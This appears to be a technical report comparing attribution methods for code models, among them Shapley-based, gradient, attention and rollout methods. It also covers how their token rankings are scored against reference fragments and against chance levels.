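φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

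where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The bracket is the change in output when the feature joins the set. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when all the features are in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change a feature causes as features enter one by one, over all possible orders.

Two tokens can enter in only two orders. In the first toy model, whichever token enters first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. In the second model, the token that enters first adds nothing and the other raises the output to 1, so each again averages 0.5.

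| Method | min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) | *x*₁·*x*₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Removing one token at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give different scores on the second model because they take different paths from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat the baseline and the input as opposite corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. Shapley values average over paths along the edges, which switch each feature from its baseline value to its input value in a single step. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, along which all features change together, so its scores reflect that the output responds more strongly to *x*₂ than to *x*₁. If each feature's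 change is split into many small steps, and the steps for all features are taken in random order, the paths stay close to the diagonal and the Shapley values approach Integrated Gradients.

For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with the input (1, 3) and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ all the credit, because only the smaller value limits the output. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because both must be present. Neither answer is clearly wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective. (For a similar example with the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but the formula gives 1/2 each there too.) For code, Shapley values seem closer to what most users want to know, which is what happens when a token is absent. A token is either in the program or not, so the intermediate points on the straight line that Integrated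 Gradients follows from the baseline to the input don't correspond to any program.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. People often cite this as a reason to prefer SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem applies only once the value function *v* is fixed. Researchers define *v* in many ways, which lead to very different scores.

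### What removing a token means

A network trained on complete inputs has no way to represent an absent token, so another value must replace it. Sarpong and Commey list three ways to define *v*(*S*). The simplest replaces every absent token with a fixed baseline value, such as an all-zero embedding or a mask token. The second fills in values from other examples and averages the outputs. The third does the same but uses only examples that agree with the input on all the features in *S*. The last two give the same result only if the features are statistically independent, which tokens in a program are not.

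Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the third way, as a conditional expectation, and then simplify it for computation. If the features are independent, the average can be taken over all examples. If the model is also linear, one run with each missing feature set to its average is enough. Neither assumption holds for a code model, and the average of two token IDs is meaningless. In practice, SHAP on code usually means replacing the missing tokens with a fixed baseline.

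The original definition would also cause problems when computed from data. The computation starts with all the training examples and discards those that don't match the input's first feature, then those that don't match its second, and so on. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of the input's values is unique in the data, no other example is left after the first feature. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the possible orders gives every feature the same score. With programs, a few rare names would usually be enough to leave only the program itself.

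The conditional definition can also give credit to features that the model ignores. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model outputs *y*² and ignores *x*, but the rare input (5, 5) is the only one in which either value is 5. Knowing *x* therefore reveals *y*, and each gets half the credit. They saw the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten variables didn't affect the output but still received non-zero scores. This is a serious defect for anyone trying to find out which tokens a code model relies on. If loops in the training data usually use the name `i`, the keyword `for` could get credit even if the model responds only to `i`.

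A fixed baseline avoids this, because a token the model ignores always gets zero. But how a feature is switched off still matters. LIME and SHAP do it by setting input entries to 0, as Warnecke and colleagues describe. In a malware detector with one entry per possible permission, 0 means that the app doesn't request the permission. But in a sequence of token numbers, 0 is itself a token. In CodeBERT's vocabulary, it is the marker that opens the input, so setting entries to 0 would scatter opening markers through the program. Deleting the token instead is closer to how Wang and colleagues searched for minimal fragments, but it changes the position of every later token.

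### Estimating Shapley values

The exact formula requires the model's output for every subset of tokens, so all practical methods approximate it. The most direct approach is to add the tokens in random orders and average how much each one changes the output. Each order takes about one model run per token.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression instead. It runs the model on a sample of token subsets and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which tokens are present. The coefficients become the scores. LIME works in the same way but weights the subsets by a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression recovers the Shapley values if a subset with *s* of the *d* tokens has the weight

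(*d* − 1) / (C(*d*, *s*) · *s* · (*d* − *s*)),

where C(*d*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty program and the complete one, which forces the scores to add up to the difference in output. Subsets with only one token present or only one missing have the largest weights, because they show the effect of a single token most clearly. For 500 tokens, these 1,000 subsets account for about 15% of the total weight of all 2⁵⁰⁰.

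In the toy models, the regression fits two subsets, each with one token present. Both subsets give an output of 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. Since the two coefficients must add up to 1, the best fit in both models is 0.5 each, which matches the Shapley values.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, compares regression with averaging over random orders. Regression gave much more accurate estimates on two decision trees, one that used 10 features and one that used 3 out of 100. The regression included a penalty that limits the coefficients, which helps when few features matter. That may suit code models, since the minimal fragments that Wang and colleagues found average six to ten tokens. Without a penalty, a regression for 500 tokens has 499 free coefficients and needs at least that many model runs to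 determine them. Because the subsets are random, repeating KernelSHAP can produce a different ranking, whereas Integrated Gradients with fixed settings gives the same ranking every time.

Other approximations use the network's internal values. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the model on the input and on the baseline and records how much each unit's output differs between the two. It then works backwards, dividing each unit's difference among the units that feed into it. In a weighted sum, each input gets its weight times its own difference. For a nonlinear function of one input, DeepLIFT replaces the slope used in an ordinary backward pass with the change in output divided by the change in input.

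A network can compute the first toy model as *y* = 1 − *h*, where *h* = max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂). Between the baseline and the input, the inner value 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ falls from 1 to −1, and *h* falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the change in *h* by the change in the inner value, which gives 1/2, although the slope at the input is 0. Each token lowers the inner value by 1, so DeepLIFT credits it with lowering *h* by 1/2 and raising *y* by 1/2. This is the same result as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give, and DeepLIFT gets it with a single backward pass.

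These two rules don't cover units that multiply two activations, as transformers do when they apply attention, so transformers need extra rules or a fallback to ordinary gradients. AttnLRP, a method related to DeepLIFT that Pintore and colleagues also tested, has its own rules for these multiplications.

Lundberg and Lee combined DeepLIFT with Shapley values in Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of the network and passes them backwards through it. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes Deep SHAP as averaging DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, so that the averaged scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baselines. It appears in some software as DeepLiftSHAP.

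Scores computed layer by layer can depend on how the network arranges the calculation, as Sundararajan and Najmi show. For example, if the second toy model first squares *x*₂ and then multiplies by *x*₁, the last multiplication splits the credit equally and each token gets 1/2. If it first computes *x*₁·*x*₂ and then multiplies by *x*₂ again, the second *x*₂ gets half the credit, and *x*₁ and the first *x*₂ split the other half. The tokens then get 1/4 and 3/4, although the function is the same.

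GradientSHAP picks a random baseline from a set and a random point on the line between that baseline and the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline, then averages the results over many draws. This is Integrated Gradients with random steps and several baselines. With only the zero baseline, it gives 1/3 and 2/3 on average for the second toy model, while the Shapley values are both 1/2.

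The label "SHAP" therefore covers methods that can disagree even on a function of two variables. Wang and colleagues describe the zero baseline they used for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but not which SHAP approximation they chose or how many samples and steps they used. This makes their scores hard to reproduce and leaves it unclear which method produced their SHAP results.

### Choosing the baseline input

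Integrated Gradients and the Shapley methods explain the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for a baseline. If a detector gives a function a vulnerability score of 0.9 and the baseline 0.6, only 0.3 is divided among the function's tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that contains no information and has an output near zero. They use a black picture for images and an all-zero embedding for every word in text. An all-zero embedding is not a valid word, but they argue that it can serve as an uninformative baseline because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

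With a zero baseline, the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) is the embedding itself, so tokens with short vectors tend to get low scores. With a mask or padding baseline, the factor is the embedding's difference from that baseline vector, which favours different tokens. Changing the baseline also changes the path, and the model may behave differently along it. In the planted-feature tests by Bastings and colleagues, the choice of baseline alone determined whether Integrated Gradients nearly always found the planted word or mostly missed it.

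In work on code, Wang and colleagues used zeros as the baseline, while Pintore and colleagues give a sequence of padding tokens as an example. Padding normally fills unused space at the end of the input, where the model ignores it, so a program made entirely of padding is also an unusual input. Mask tokens are less unusual for CodeBERT because its initial training included filling them in, but later training for a specific task normally doesn't include them.

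The choice of baseline also depends on the task. In *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a separate baseline for each of their three tasks: program classification, code search and clone detection. Clone detection shows why one baseline may not suit all three. Their clone detector subtracts one program's embedding from the other's. Two blank programs give a difference of zero, just as two identical programs do, so a pair of blanks looks like a perfect clone.

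A baseline can keep some of the input's tokens, which then get a score of zero. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues keep the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set all other embeddings to zero. Someone who only wants to know which names matter in a program could keep the keywords and punctuation and blank out the names. The scores would then explain how the model's output for the program differs from its output for the same program without names, which is a narrower comparison but easier to interpret.

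Averaging over several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the choice of baselines still determines what the scores mean. For a vulnerability detector, using safe functions as baselines would show what distinguishes the input function from safe code, while using random functions would show what distinguishes it from typical code.

### Choosing the output to explain

A classifier computes a number for each label, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Either can serve as *f*(*x*). *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for explaining transformers that uses logits by default, because each label's probability depends on the logits of all the labels. When seq-GNN names a function, for example, a token can raise the probability of `addItem` just by lowering the logit of `retQueue`. The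 token gets credit if *f*(*x*) is the probability of `addItem`, but none if *f*(*x*) is the logit of `addItem`. A minimal fragment depends on which name scores highest, so the difference between the two highest logits would suit tests against such fragments better than a single logit or probability.

Probabilities also saturate. In a detector with a single logit, the gradient of the probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the logit. At *p* = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01. It shrinks all plain gradient scores equally, so their ranking doesn't change. In Integrated Gradients, the factor varies along the path and is largest where *p* is near 0.5. Tokens that strongly affect the logit there get more weight, which can change the ranking.

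Models that generate code make a separate prediction for every output token, so a complete explanation is a table with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. Sundararajan and colleagues made such a table for translation in 2017. Interpreto lets users select an output token and see the scores for it. Users can also explain the whole output by using the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. With both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, an input token's score for this sum equals the sum of its scores for the individual log-probabilities. In a decoder-only model, however, the input for each new token includes the output generated so far. If those earlier output tokens are treated as features, they may receive much of the credit instead of the prompt.

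A single output token can be a poor target when several would do. If a model is about to name a loop variable, `i`, `idx` and `index` may be almost equally likely, and explaining why it chose one of them does little to explain why a name belongs there. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer three targets for decoder-only models. The first is the logit of a chosen token, as in older methods. The second is the direction in which a small change to the final hidden state (the vector from which the model computes its logits) most alters the whole probability distribution. The third is the length of that vector, which controls how confident the model is.

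For each target, a token's score is the length of the gradient vector for its embedding. One backward pass scores all tokens, with no baseline to choose. Liu and colleagues compared the methods by removing tokens and measuring the effect, using six language models and two datasets of ordinary text, but no code. The two new targets did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. Because the scores are lengths of local gradients, they don't show whether a token supports or opposes a prediction. Like plain saliency, they are also subject to saturation where the network's internal functions are flat.

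### Grouping subwords

When a model splits a name into subwords, the user has to choose how to combine their scores. Interpreto reports scores per word by default, because subwords are hard to interpret. With Integrated Gradients, the user can add up the subword scores afterwards, and completeness still holds.

Shapley methods can also treat the whole name as one feature and remove all its pieces together, which can give a different score from adding up the pieces' scores. Suppose the output is *x*₁·*x*₂·*x*₃, all three values are 1, and the first two are pieces of the same name. If the pieces are scored separately, each of the three tokens gets 1/3, so the name gets 2/3 in total. If the name is scored as one feature, it gets only 1/2. Integrated Gradients also gives each piece 1/3, so adding up its scores gives the name 2/3 as well. Adding up scores can therefore favour names that the tokenizer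 splits into many pieces. Averaging them avoids this but understates the name's importance when only one piece matters.

The same approach works for larger groups. Treating all occurrences of a variable as one feature avoids the saturation problem, because removing the group leaves no copy behind. Whole lines can also be features, which suits tests on vulnerable lines. FeatureSHAP groups the parts of a prompt. Larger groups greatly reduce the computation KernelSHAP needs, but they can't show which token within a group mattered.

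### Cost for a 500-token function

A function of 500 tokens just fits into CodeBERT, which accepts 512. The table gives the number of passes through the model for one prediction and one target. Methods that only need forward passes can also explain models whose weights aren't public, as long as those models return scores.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency or gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
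| DeepLIFT, one baseline | 2 | 1 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, 20 baselines | 21 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 300 | 300 |
| GradientSHAP, 50 random points | 50 | 50 |
| Removing one token at a time | 501 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, 3,048 subsets | about 3,050 | 0 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 50,000 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 0 |

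The figure for KernelSHAP is the default in Lundberg and Lee's software, which uses 2,048 subsets plus two for each feature. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 50 steps of Integrated Gradients take about as much computation as 150 forward passes, or a twentieth of what KernelSHAP needs. Poché and colleagues say their library typically uses 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations. Those numbers are fine for a sentence, but 100 forward passes are too few to determine separate KernelSHAP scores for 500 tokens, and 20 steps are at the lower end of what Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for Integrated Gradients.

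Integrated Gradients can need more passes than KernelSHAP when the user wants scores for every token of generated code. It needs a separate backward pass per output token at each step, so 100 output tokens and 50 steps take 5,000 backward passes. KernelSHAP can reuse the same 3,050 or so forward passes for all 100 tokens, because a single forward pass over a fixed output gives the probabilities of all its tokens.

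## Scoring tokens with attention weights

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley methods need extra passes through the model, whereas a network that uses attention computes its attention weights while making the prediction. In code2vec, each weight belongs to a path between two tokens, and in a transformer it belongs to an ordered pair of tokens in one head of one layer, so ranking tokens requires combining the weights into one score per token. Researchers do this in several ways.

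### Paths in code2vec

A path context is one of code2vec's leaf-to-leaf paths together with the tokens at its two ends. In the statement `x = 7`, the path climbs from `x` to the assignment node and comes down to `7`. The model combines the embeddings of the two tokens and the path into one vector *c*ᵢ and compares it with a learned vector *a*:

αᵢ = exp(*c*ᵢ · *a*) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ · *a*).

This operation, called softmax, turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The model then adds up the vectors αᵢ*c*ᵢ and predicts the function's name from the total. Alon and colleagues point out that the same path can get a high weight with some tokens at its ends and a low one with others. Each weight also depends on the other paths in the function. A weight of 0.1 is large among 200 paths, where the average is 0.005, but small among five, where the average is 0.2.

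Only some pairs of tokens have a path in the model's input. A function with 30 leaves has 435 pairs, but code2vec takes at most 200 path contexts. By default, it also leaves out paths longer than 8 or wider than 3, where width is the distance between branches at the top of the path. *On using distributed representations of source code for the detection of C security vulnerabilities* (2021) keeps these length and width limits. A token whose paths are all left out gets no attention, which is correct because the model never receives it.

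The weights therefore rank paths, while a minimal fragment consists of tokens. *Towards Generation of Visual Attention Map for Source Code* (2019) scores each token by adding up the weights of all its paths. Suppose a function had four paths: `mItems`–`add` with a weight of 0.4, `mItems`–`position` and `add`–`position` with 0.15 each, and `log`–`"Add item;"` with 0.3. Then `mItems` and `add` would score 0.55, and `position` and `log` would tie at 0.3. If each token got the weight of its highest-weighted path instead, `log` would score twice as much as `position`. Adding up the weights favours tokens that occur in many paths, and neither rule shows which end of a path mattered. *Multi-context Attention Fusion Neural Network for Software Vulnerability Identification* (2021), which uses a different network, carries path weights over to tree nodes and then to lines of code.

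### Rows and columns in a transformer

A transformer has many sets of attention weights. Each layer contains several heads, and each head multiplies every token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head then compares every query with every key:

*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ),

where *d*ₖ is the length of a key vector and the softmax applies to each row separately. The entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* puts on token *j*. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors *v*ⱼ, each multiplied by *A*ᵢⱼ.

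CodeBERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 matrices. For an input of 512 tokens, each matrix has 262,144 entries, or about 38 million in total. The usual score is received attention, which adds up a token's column. The direction of the sum matters, as a head with three tokens shows:

| | On token 1 | On token 2 | On token 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from token 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
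| Weights from token 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weights from token 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Received attention | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | |

Every row adds up to 1 because of the softmax, so row sums can't rank anything. The columns put token 1 first.

The formula Pintore and colleagues give for their attention score sums each token's row of attention weights. Each row sums to 1 per head, so with 12 heads every token would score 12, and a line's score would be 12 times its number of tokens. Their software can't have computed the scores this way, because they would be the same in every layer, and the paper reports different agreement with the vulnerable lines for the first and last layers (0.124 and 0.094 for CodeBERT trained on Big-Vul). The formula probably has two indices swapped, since the paper's text describes each token *x*ⱼ "attending to the token" *x*ᵢ, which fits the attention a token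 receives.

### First layer or all twelve

The detector LineVul uses attention to locate vulnerable lines, but it is similarly unclear which layers the scores come from. In the LineVul paper, Fu and Tantithamthavorn describe summing the attention scores from all 12 encoder layers, whereas Pintore and colleagues write that LineVul uses only the first layer.

The LineVul code confirms what Pintore and colleagues report. It selects the weights with the expression `attentions[0][0]`. According to the documentation quoted in the forum thread *What is the dimensionality of output_attentions?*, the software library returns attention as a list with one entry per layer, each with the dimensions batch, heads, length and length. The first zero therefore selects the first layer, and the second selects the first program in the batch. The code then loops over that layer's 12 heads and adds up their weights.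 The loop variable for each head is named `layer_attention`, which may explain the description in the paper, since CodeBERT has as many heads as layers.

LineVul's code sums the columns of the attention matrix within each head of the first layer, so a token's score is the attention it receives in that layer. The code sets the scores of the opening and closing markers to zero, then sums the remaining token scores in each line. Because attention weights are never negative, longer lines tend to score higher, as they do when absolute values are summed.

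The column sums also include rows for padding, which LineVul adds to bring short inputs up to 512 tokens. The network puts no weight on padding, but each padding position still has a row of weights on the real tokens. For a function of 100 tokens, 412 of the 512 rows in the sum come from padding. Anyone who reimplements the score should leave those rows out or at least check how much they change the ranking.

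The information that attention weights can reflect depends on the layer. In the first layer, the vectors contain only each token's embedding and position, so the weights can't depend on anything that later layers compute about the program. Pintore and colleagues also tested the last layer because later layers tend to represent information more specific to the predicted class.

A classifier like LineVul uses only the final vector of the opening marker, so only the marker's row of the last layer's attention matrix can affect the output. Received attention, however, adds up all 512 rows. In earlier layers, the row of any real token can matter, because later layers can pass its result on to the marker.

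In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people had labelled as important, using the attention weights between the marker and each word in BERT's last layer. On film reviews, the marker-to-word weights gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.397, against 0.269 for the word-to-marker weights. On hate speech, the word-to-marker weights did better, with 0.503 against 0.484. The word-to-marker weights can help predict which words people will label, but they can't explain why BERT gave its answer, because they have no effect on its prediction.

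### Combining heads, and models that read left to right

Summing attention weights across the heads of a layer gives the same token ranking as averaging them, because the results differ only by a constant factor. Taking the maximum can give a different ranking. If one of twelve heads puts a weight of 0.9 on a token and the other eleven put 0.01 on it, the average is 0.084. A token with 0.1 from every head has a higher average but a much lower maximum.

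In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues used both the mean and the maximum attention weight across all layers and heads of three language models, including the code models CodeGen and InCoder. They included the maximum to pick up strong signals that occur in only a few heads. However, a large maximum may be unrelated to the task, because a head that always attends to the previous token can have the largest weights in the network.

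Decoder-only models such as these also bias the scores toward early tokens, because each token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can receive attention from every row, and the last token from just one. For example, if a head with three tokens spreads the attention in each row evenly, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the column sums are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Paltenghi and colleagues correct for this by averaging only the nonzero entries in each column. Here that gives 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33, which reduces the advantage of early tokens but doesn't remove it.

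To explain a single generated token, the user can replace column sums with the attention row of the position from which the model predicts that token. The scores are then specific to that output, whereas received attention gives the same ranking whichever output the user wants to explain.

Paltenghi and colleagues also propose follow-up attention, which links tokens instead of scoring them one by one. It compares the column of one token in a layer with the column of another token in the next layer. The link is strong if the same positions put weight on the first token in one layer and on the second token in the next. The method is designed to predict which line a programmer will look at next, so it doesn't produce the ranking needed for tests against a reference set.

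### Attention rollout

After the first layer, a position holds information about more than one token, so a large weight on the position of `ptr` may bring in information that came from `free` one layer earlier. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, traces this flow of information by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers.

For example, an input might consist of an opening marker, `free` and `ptr`. In the first layer, `ptr` puts 0.8 of its attention weight on `free` and 0.2 on itself, while the other two tokens put all their weight on themselves. In the second layer, the marker puts 0.9 on `ptr` and 0.1 on itself. The marker's second-layer weights alone give `ptr` a score of 0.9 and `free` a score of 0. Multiplying the two layers' attention matrices gives `free` 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and `ptr` 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

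But a transformer layer also has a skip connection, which adds each position's old vector to the output of its attention heads. Rollout represents this by averaging every attention matrix with the identity matrix, so that half of each position's weight stays where it is. In the example, `free` then gets 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 and `ptr` gets 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, which reverses the order again. The equal split is an assumption, since the real contributions of the old vector and the heads vary across layers and tokens.

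Rollout includes the other layers but still uses only the attention weights, so it can't distinguish a head that the rest of the network uses from one that it ignores. In Mihaila's tests on text, rollout matched the words people had marked no better than raw attention from the last layer. Rollout's F1 score was 0.356 on hate speech, compared with 0.362 for raw attention. On film reviews, rollout scored 0.133 and raw attention 0.327, while random marking scored 0.258. These scores measure plausibility, so they don't show which of the two methods is more faithful.

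### Adding gradients

A weight shows how much of a value vector enters the sum, but not how large that vector is or whether it affects the prediction. Gradients supply both. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the chosen output with respect to a head's result for token *i*. Since that result is the sum of the terms *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, the gradient with respect to the weight *A*ᵢⱼ is *g*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives

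*A*ᵢⱼ (*g*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ),

which estimates how much token *j* contributes to the output through this connection. The gradient passes through all later layers, so the score also reflects what they do with the information. Because it depends on the chosen output, the same program can have different scores for "vulnerable" and "safe".

Grad-ELLM, a version for decoder-only models, comes from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. It uses only the row of the position that predicts the next token, takes the gradient of that token's logit, and sets negative products to zero. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and three tokens have these weights and value vectors:

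| Token | Weight | Value vector | Gradient · value | Product | Grad-ELLM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Raw attention ranks the first token highest, but that token's value vector has no effect on the logit. The third token lowers the logit, but Grad-ELLM does not show this because it clips negative values.

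Because softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on a few tokens, Grad-ELLM in practice also replaces the softmax weights with query-key similarities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The formula then no longer describes what the network computed. When Huang and Chan deleted tokens in the order each version ranked them and counted how often the prediction changed, the original weights did better on Llama (0.284 against 0.269) and about equally well on Mistral. There would therefore be little reason to make this change in tests on code that use the ranking.

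Huang and Chan's main test removes tokens at random, favoring those with high scores, and keeps the expected number of removals equal across methods. On Llama, removing tokens by their Grad-ELLM scores changed the output more than removing them by raw attention, with an average of 0.919 against 0.768 over five text datasets. But this lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets, the averages are 0.550 for Grad-ELLM and 0.567 for raw attention. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each dataset and model using the same measures, which gives their method an advantage. Gradients make the score more relevant to the output in principle, but these results are weak evidence that they improve it in practice.

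### AttnLRP

Multiplying a weight by its gradient shows how the output depends on the weight, but not which tokens made the weight large. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also traces the weight back to those tokens. Like DeepLIFT, it works backwards from the output to the tokens, passing on an amount called "relevance". In a weighted sum, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum.

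Suppose a head combines two tokens with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 1 and 6. The result is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, so the first token's term gets 40% of the relevance and the second's gets 60%, although the first token's attention weight is four times as large. AttnLRP then splits each term's share equally between the value and the attention weight. It passes the value's half back to the token the value came from, and the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys, then to the tokens that determined them.

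AttnLRP also passes relevance through the feed-forward blocks, which rollout leaves out. These blocks process each position separately between attention steps. Including them makes AttnLRP the most complete of these methods, but its scores depend on its rules, and the rule that splits a product's relevance equally between its factors is a convention. Pintore and colleagues cite AttnLRP's greater reliability but do not test the method on code where the relevant tokens are known.

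### Cost and access

Raw attention and rollout take a single forward pass. Gradient-weighted attention and AttnLRP add one backward pass for each output they explain. On Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and Chan measured 0.31 seconds per film review for raw attention, 0.32 for Grad-ELLM, 0.63 for saliency and 6.45 for Integrated Gradients with 16 steps. Grad-ELLM's time is surprisingly close to that of raw attention, even though it needs gradients. Huang and Chan ran the older methods through a general library called Inseq, so part of the difference in times may come from the software.

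Memory can be a bigger problem than time, because the number of weights grows with the square of the input length. CodeBERT's 38 million weights for 512 tokens take about 150 megabytes at four bytes each. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces about 100 billion weights, or roughly 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Adding up the columns layer by layer avoids storing all the weights, but users still have to switch to a slower implementation of attention to get them, because fast ones never build the full matrix.

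All of these methods require access to the model's internals, even raw attention, which needs only a forward pass. Huang and Chan name this as a limitation of Grad-ELLM, which works on open models such as Llama and Mistral but not on proprietary ones.

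## Measuring top-k coverage and setting it against chance

Researchers compare attribution methods by scoring how well each ranking matches the reference set. They use at least eight formulas, and a random ranking can score 0.5% on one common measure and 56% on another. A published score therefore means little without this chance level, which few papers report. Unless credited to a paper, the chance levels and worked examples below were calculated for this report from the formulas.

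### Full coverage

Wang and colleagues take the N% of a program's features with the highest scores and check whether they include the whole minimal fragment. For a program with *n* tokens, let *R* be the reference set and *T* the *K* highest-ranked tokens, where *K* is N% of *n*. Then

full coverage at top N% = share of programs for which *R* ⊆ *T*.

The lowest-ranked reference token decides the result, so a method that ranks six of seven reference tokens first and the seventh last gets no more credit than one that misses all seven. This strictness suits minimal fragments, which can stop working when a single token is missing, but the result doesn't show how many tokens a method missed.

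A random ranking is equally likely to put any *K* of the *n* tokens on top, which makes C(*n*, *K*) possible selections. If *R* has *m* tokens, C(*n* − *m*, *K* − *m*) of these selections contain all of them, because the other *K* − *m* places can go to any of the remaining *n* − *m* tokens. The chance level is therefore

C(*n* − *m*, *K* − *m*) / C(*n*, *K*) = *K*/*n* × (*K* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × … × (*K* − *m* + 1)/(*n* − *m* + 1).

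For a program of 60 tokens, this gives:

| Tokens in fragment | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% | Top 70% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 8.6% | 24.6% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| 7 | impossible | 0.008% | 0.5% | 7.0% | 45.9% |
| 10 | impossible | under 0.001% | 0.04% | 2.0% | 31.7% |

A typical fragment in Wang and colleagues' data has seven tokens. For a fragment of that size, 10% coverage at top 50% would be about twenty times the chance level, while 46% coverage at top 90% would be no better than chance.

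The top 10% of a 60-token program is only six tokens, so even a perfect ranking can't cover a seven-token fragment unless the program has at least 70 tokens. For this test, Wang and colleagues reused the functions from their brute-force check, which were short, averaging 5.8 to 8.1 statements depending on the model. The top-10% score therefore depends partly on program length.

The `addItem` function shows how demanding this cut-off is. It has 51 tokens, so its top 10% is five tokens, and the fragment `mItems.add()` also has five if punctuation counts. A method therefore passes only if it ranks the dot and both brackets above every name outside the fragment. `mItems` appears three times in the function, but only the occurrence in the `add` call belongs to the fragment. None of Integrated Gradients' top five tokens were in the fragment, so the `mItems` it ranked fourth must have been one of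 the other two. Models that work on the syntax tree don't receive punctuation as separate tokens, which can make the same test easier for them than for CodeBERT.

The chance level for a whole dataset is the average of the chance levels for its programs. Calculating it from the average fragment size instead can be badly misleading. If half the programs have fragments of two tokens and half have fragments of ten, a random ranking covers 12% of the fragments at top 50%, but the formula gives only 1.2% for the average size of six. The difference arises because the two-token fragments account for nearly all the successes.

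A method can also score below chance. The top 90% of a 60-token program leaves out only six tokens, so a low score means that the method regularly ranks a reference token among the last six. Ranking by signed score puts tokens with large negative scores there. The section "Why attention ranks first and gradient methods miss cases" covers how this affects the comparison.

### Hits among the first lines

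Tests on vulnerable lines usually ask for much less. Top-k accuracy is the share of functions with at least one vulnerable line among the *k* highest-ranked lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn use *k* = 10, because security analysts may ignore anything further down. For a function of *L* lines, *v* of them vulnerable, the chance level is

1 − C(*L* − *v*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*).

If a function has 30 lines and two are vulnerable, a random ranking has a 1 − (20 × 19)/(30 × 29), or 56%, chance of putting at least one of them in the top ten. In a function of ten lines or fewer, every ranking scores a hit. Fu and Tantithamthavorn acknowledge this problem and report that 1,840 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions in Big-Vul have fewer than ten lines. They also tried *k* = 3 and *k* = 5, and attention still came first.

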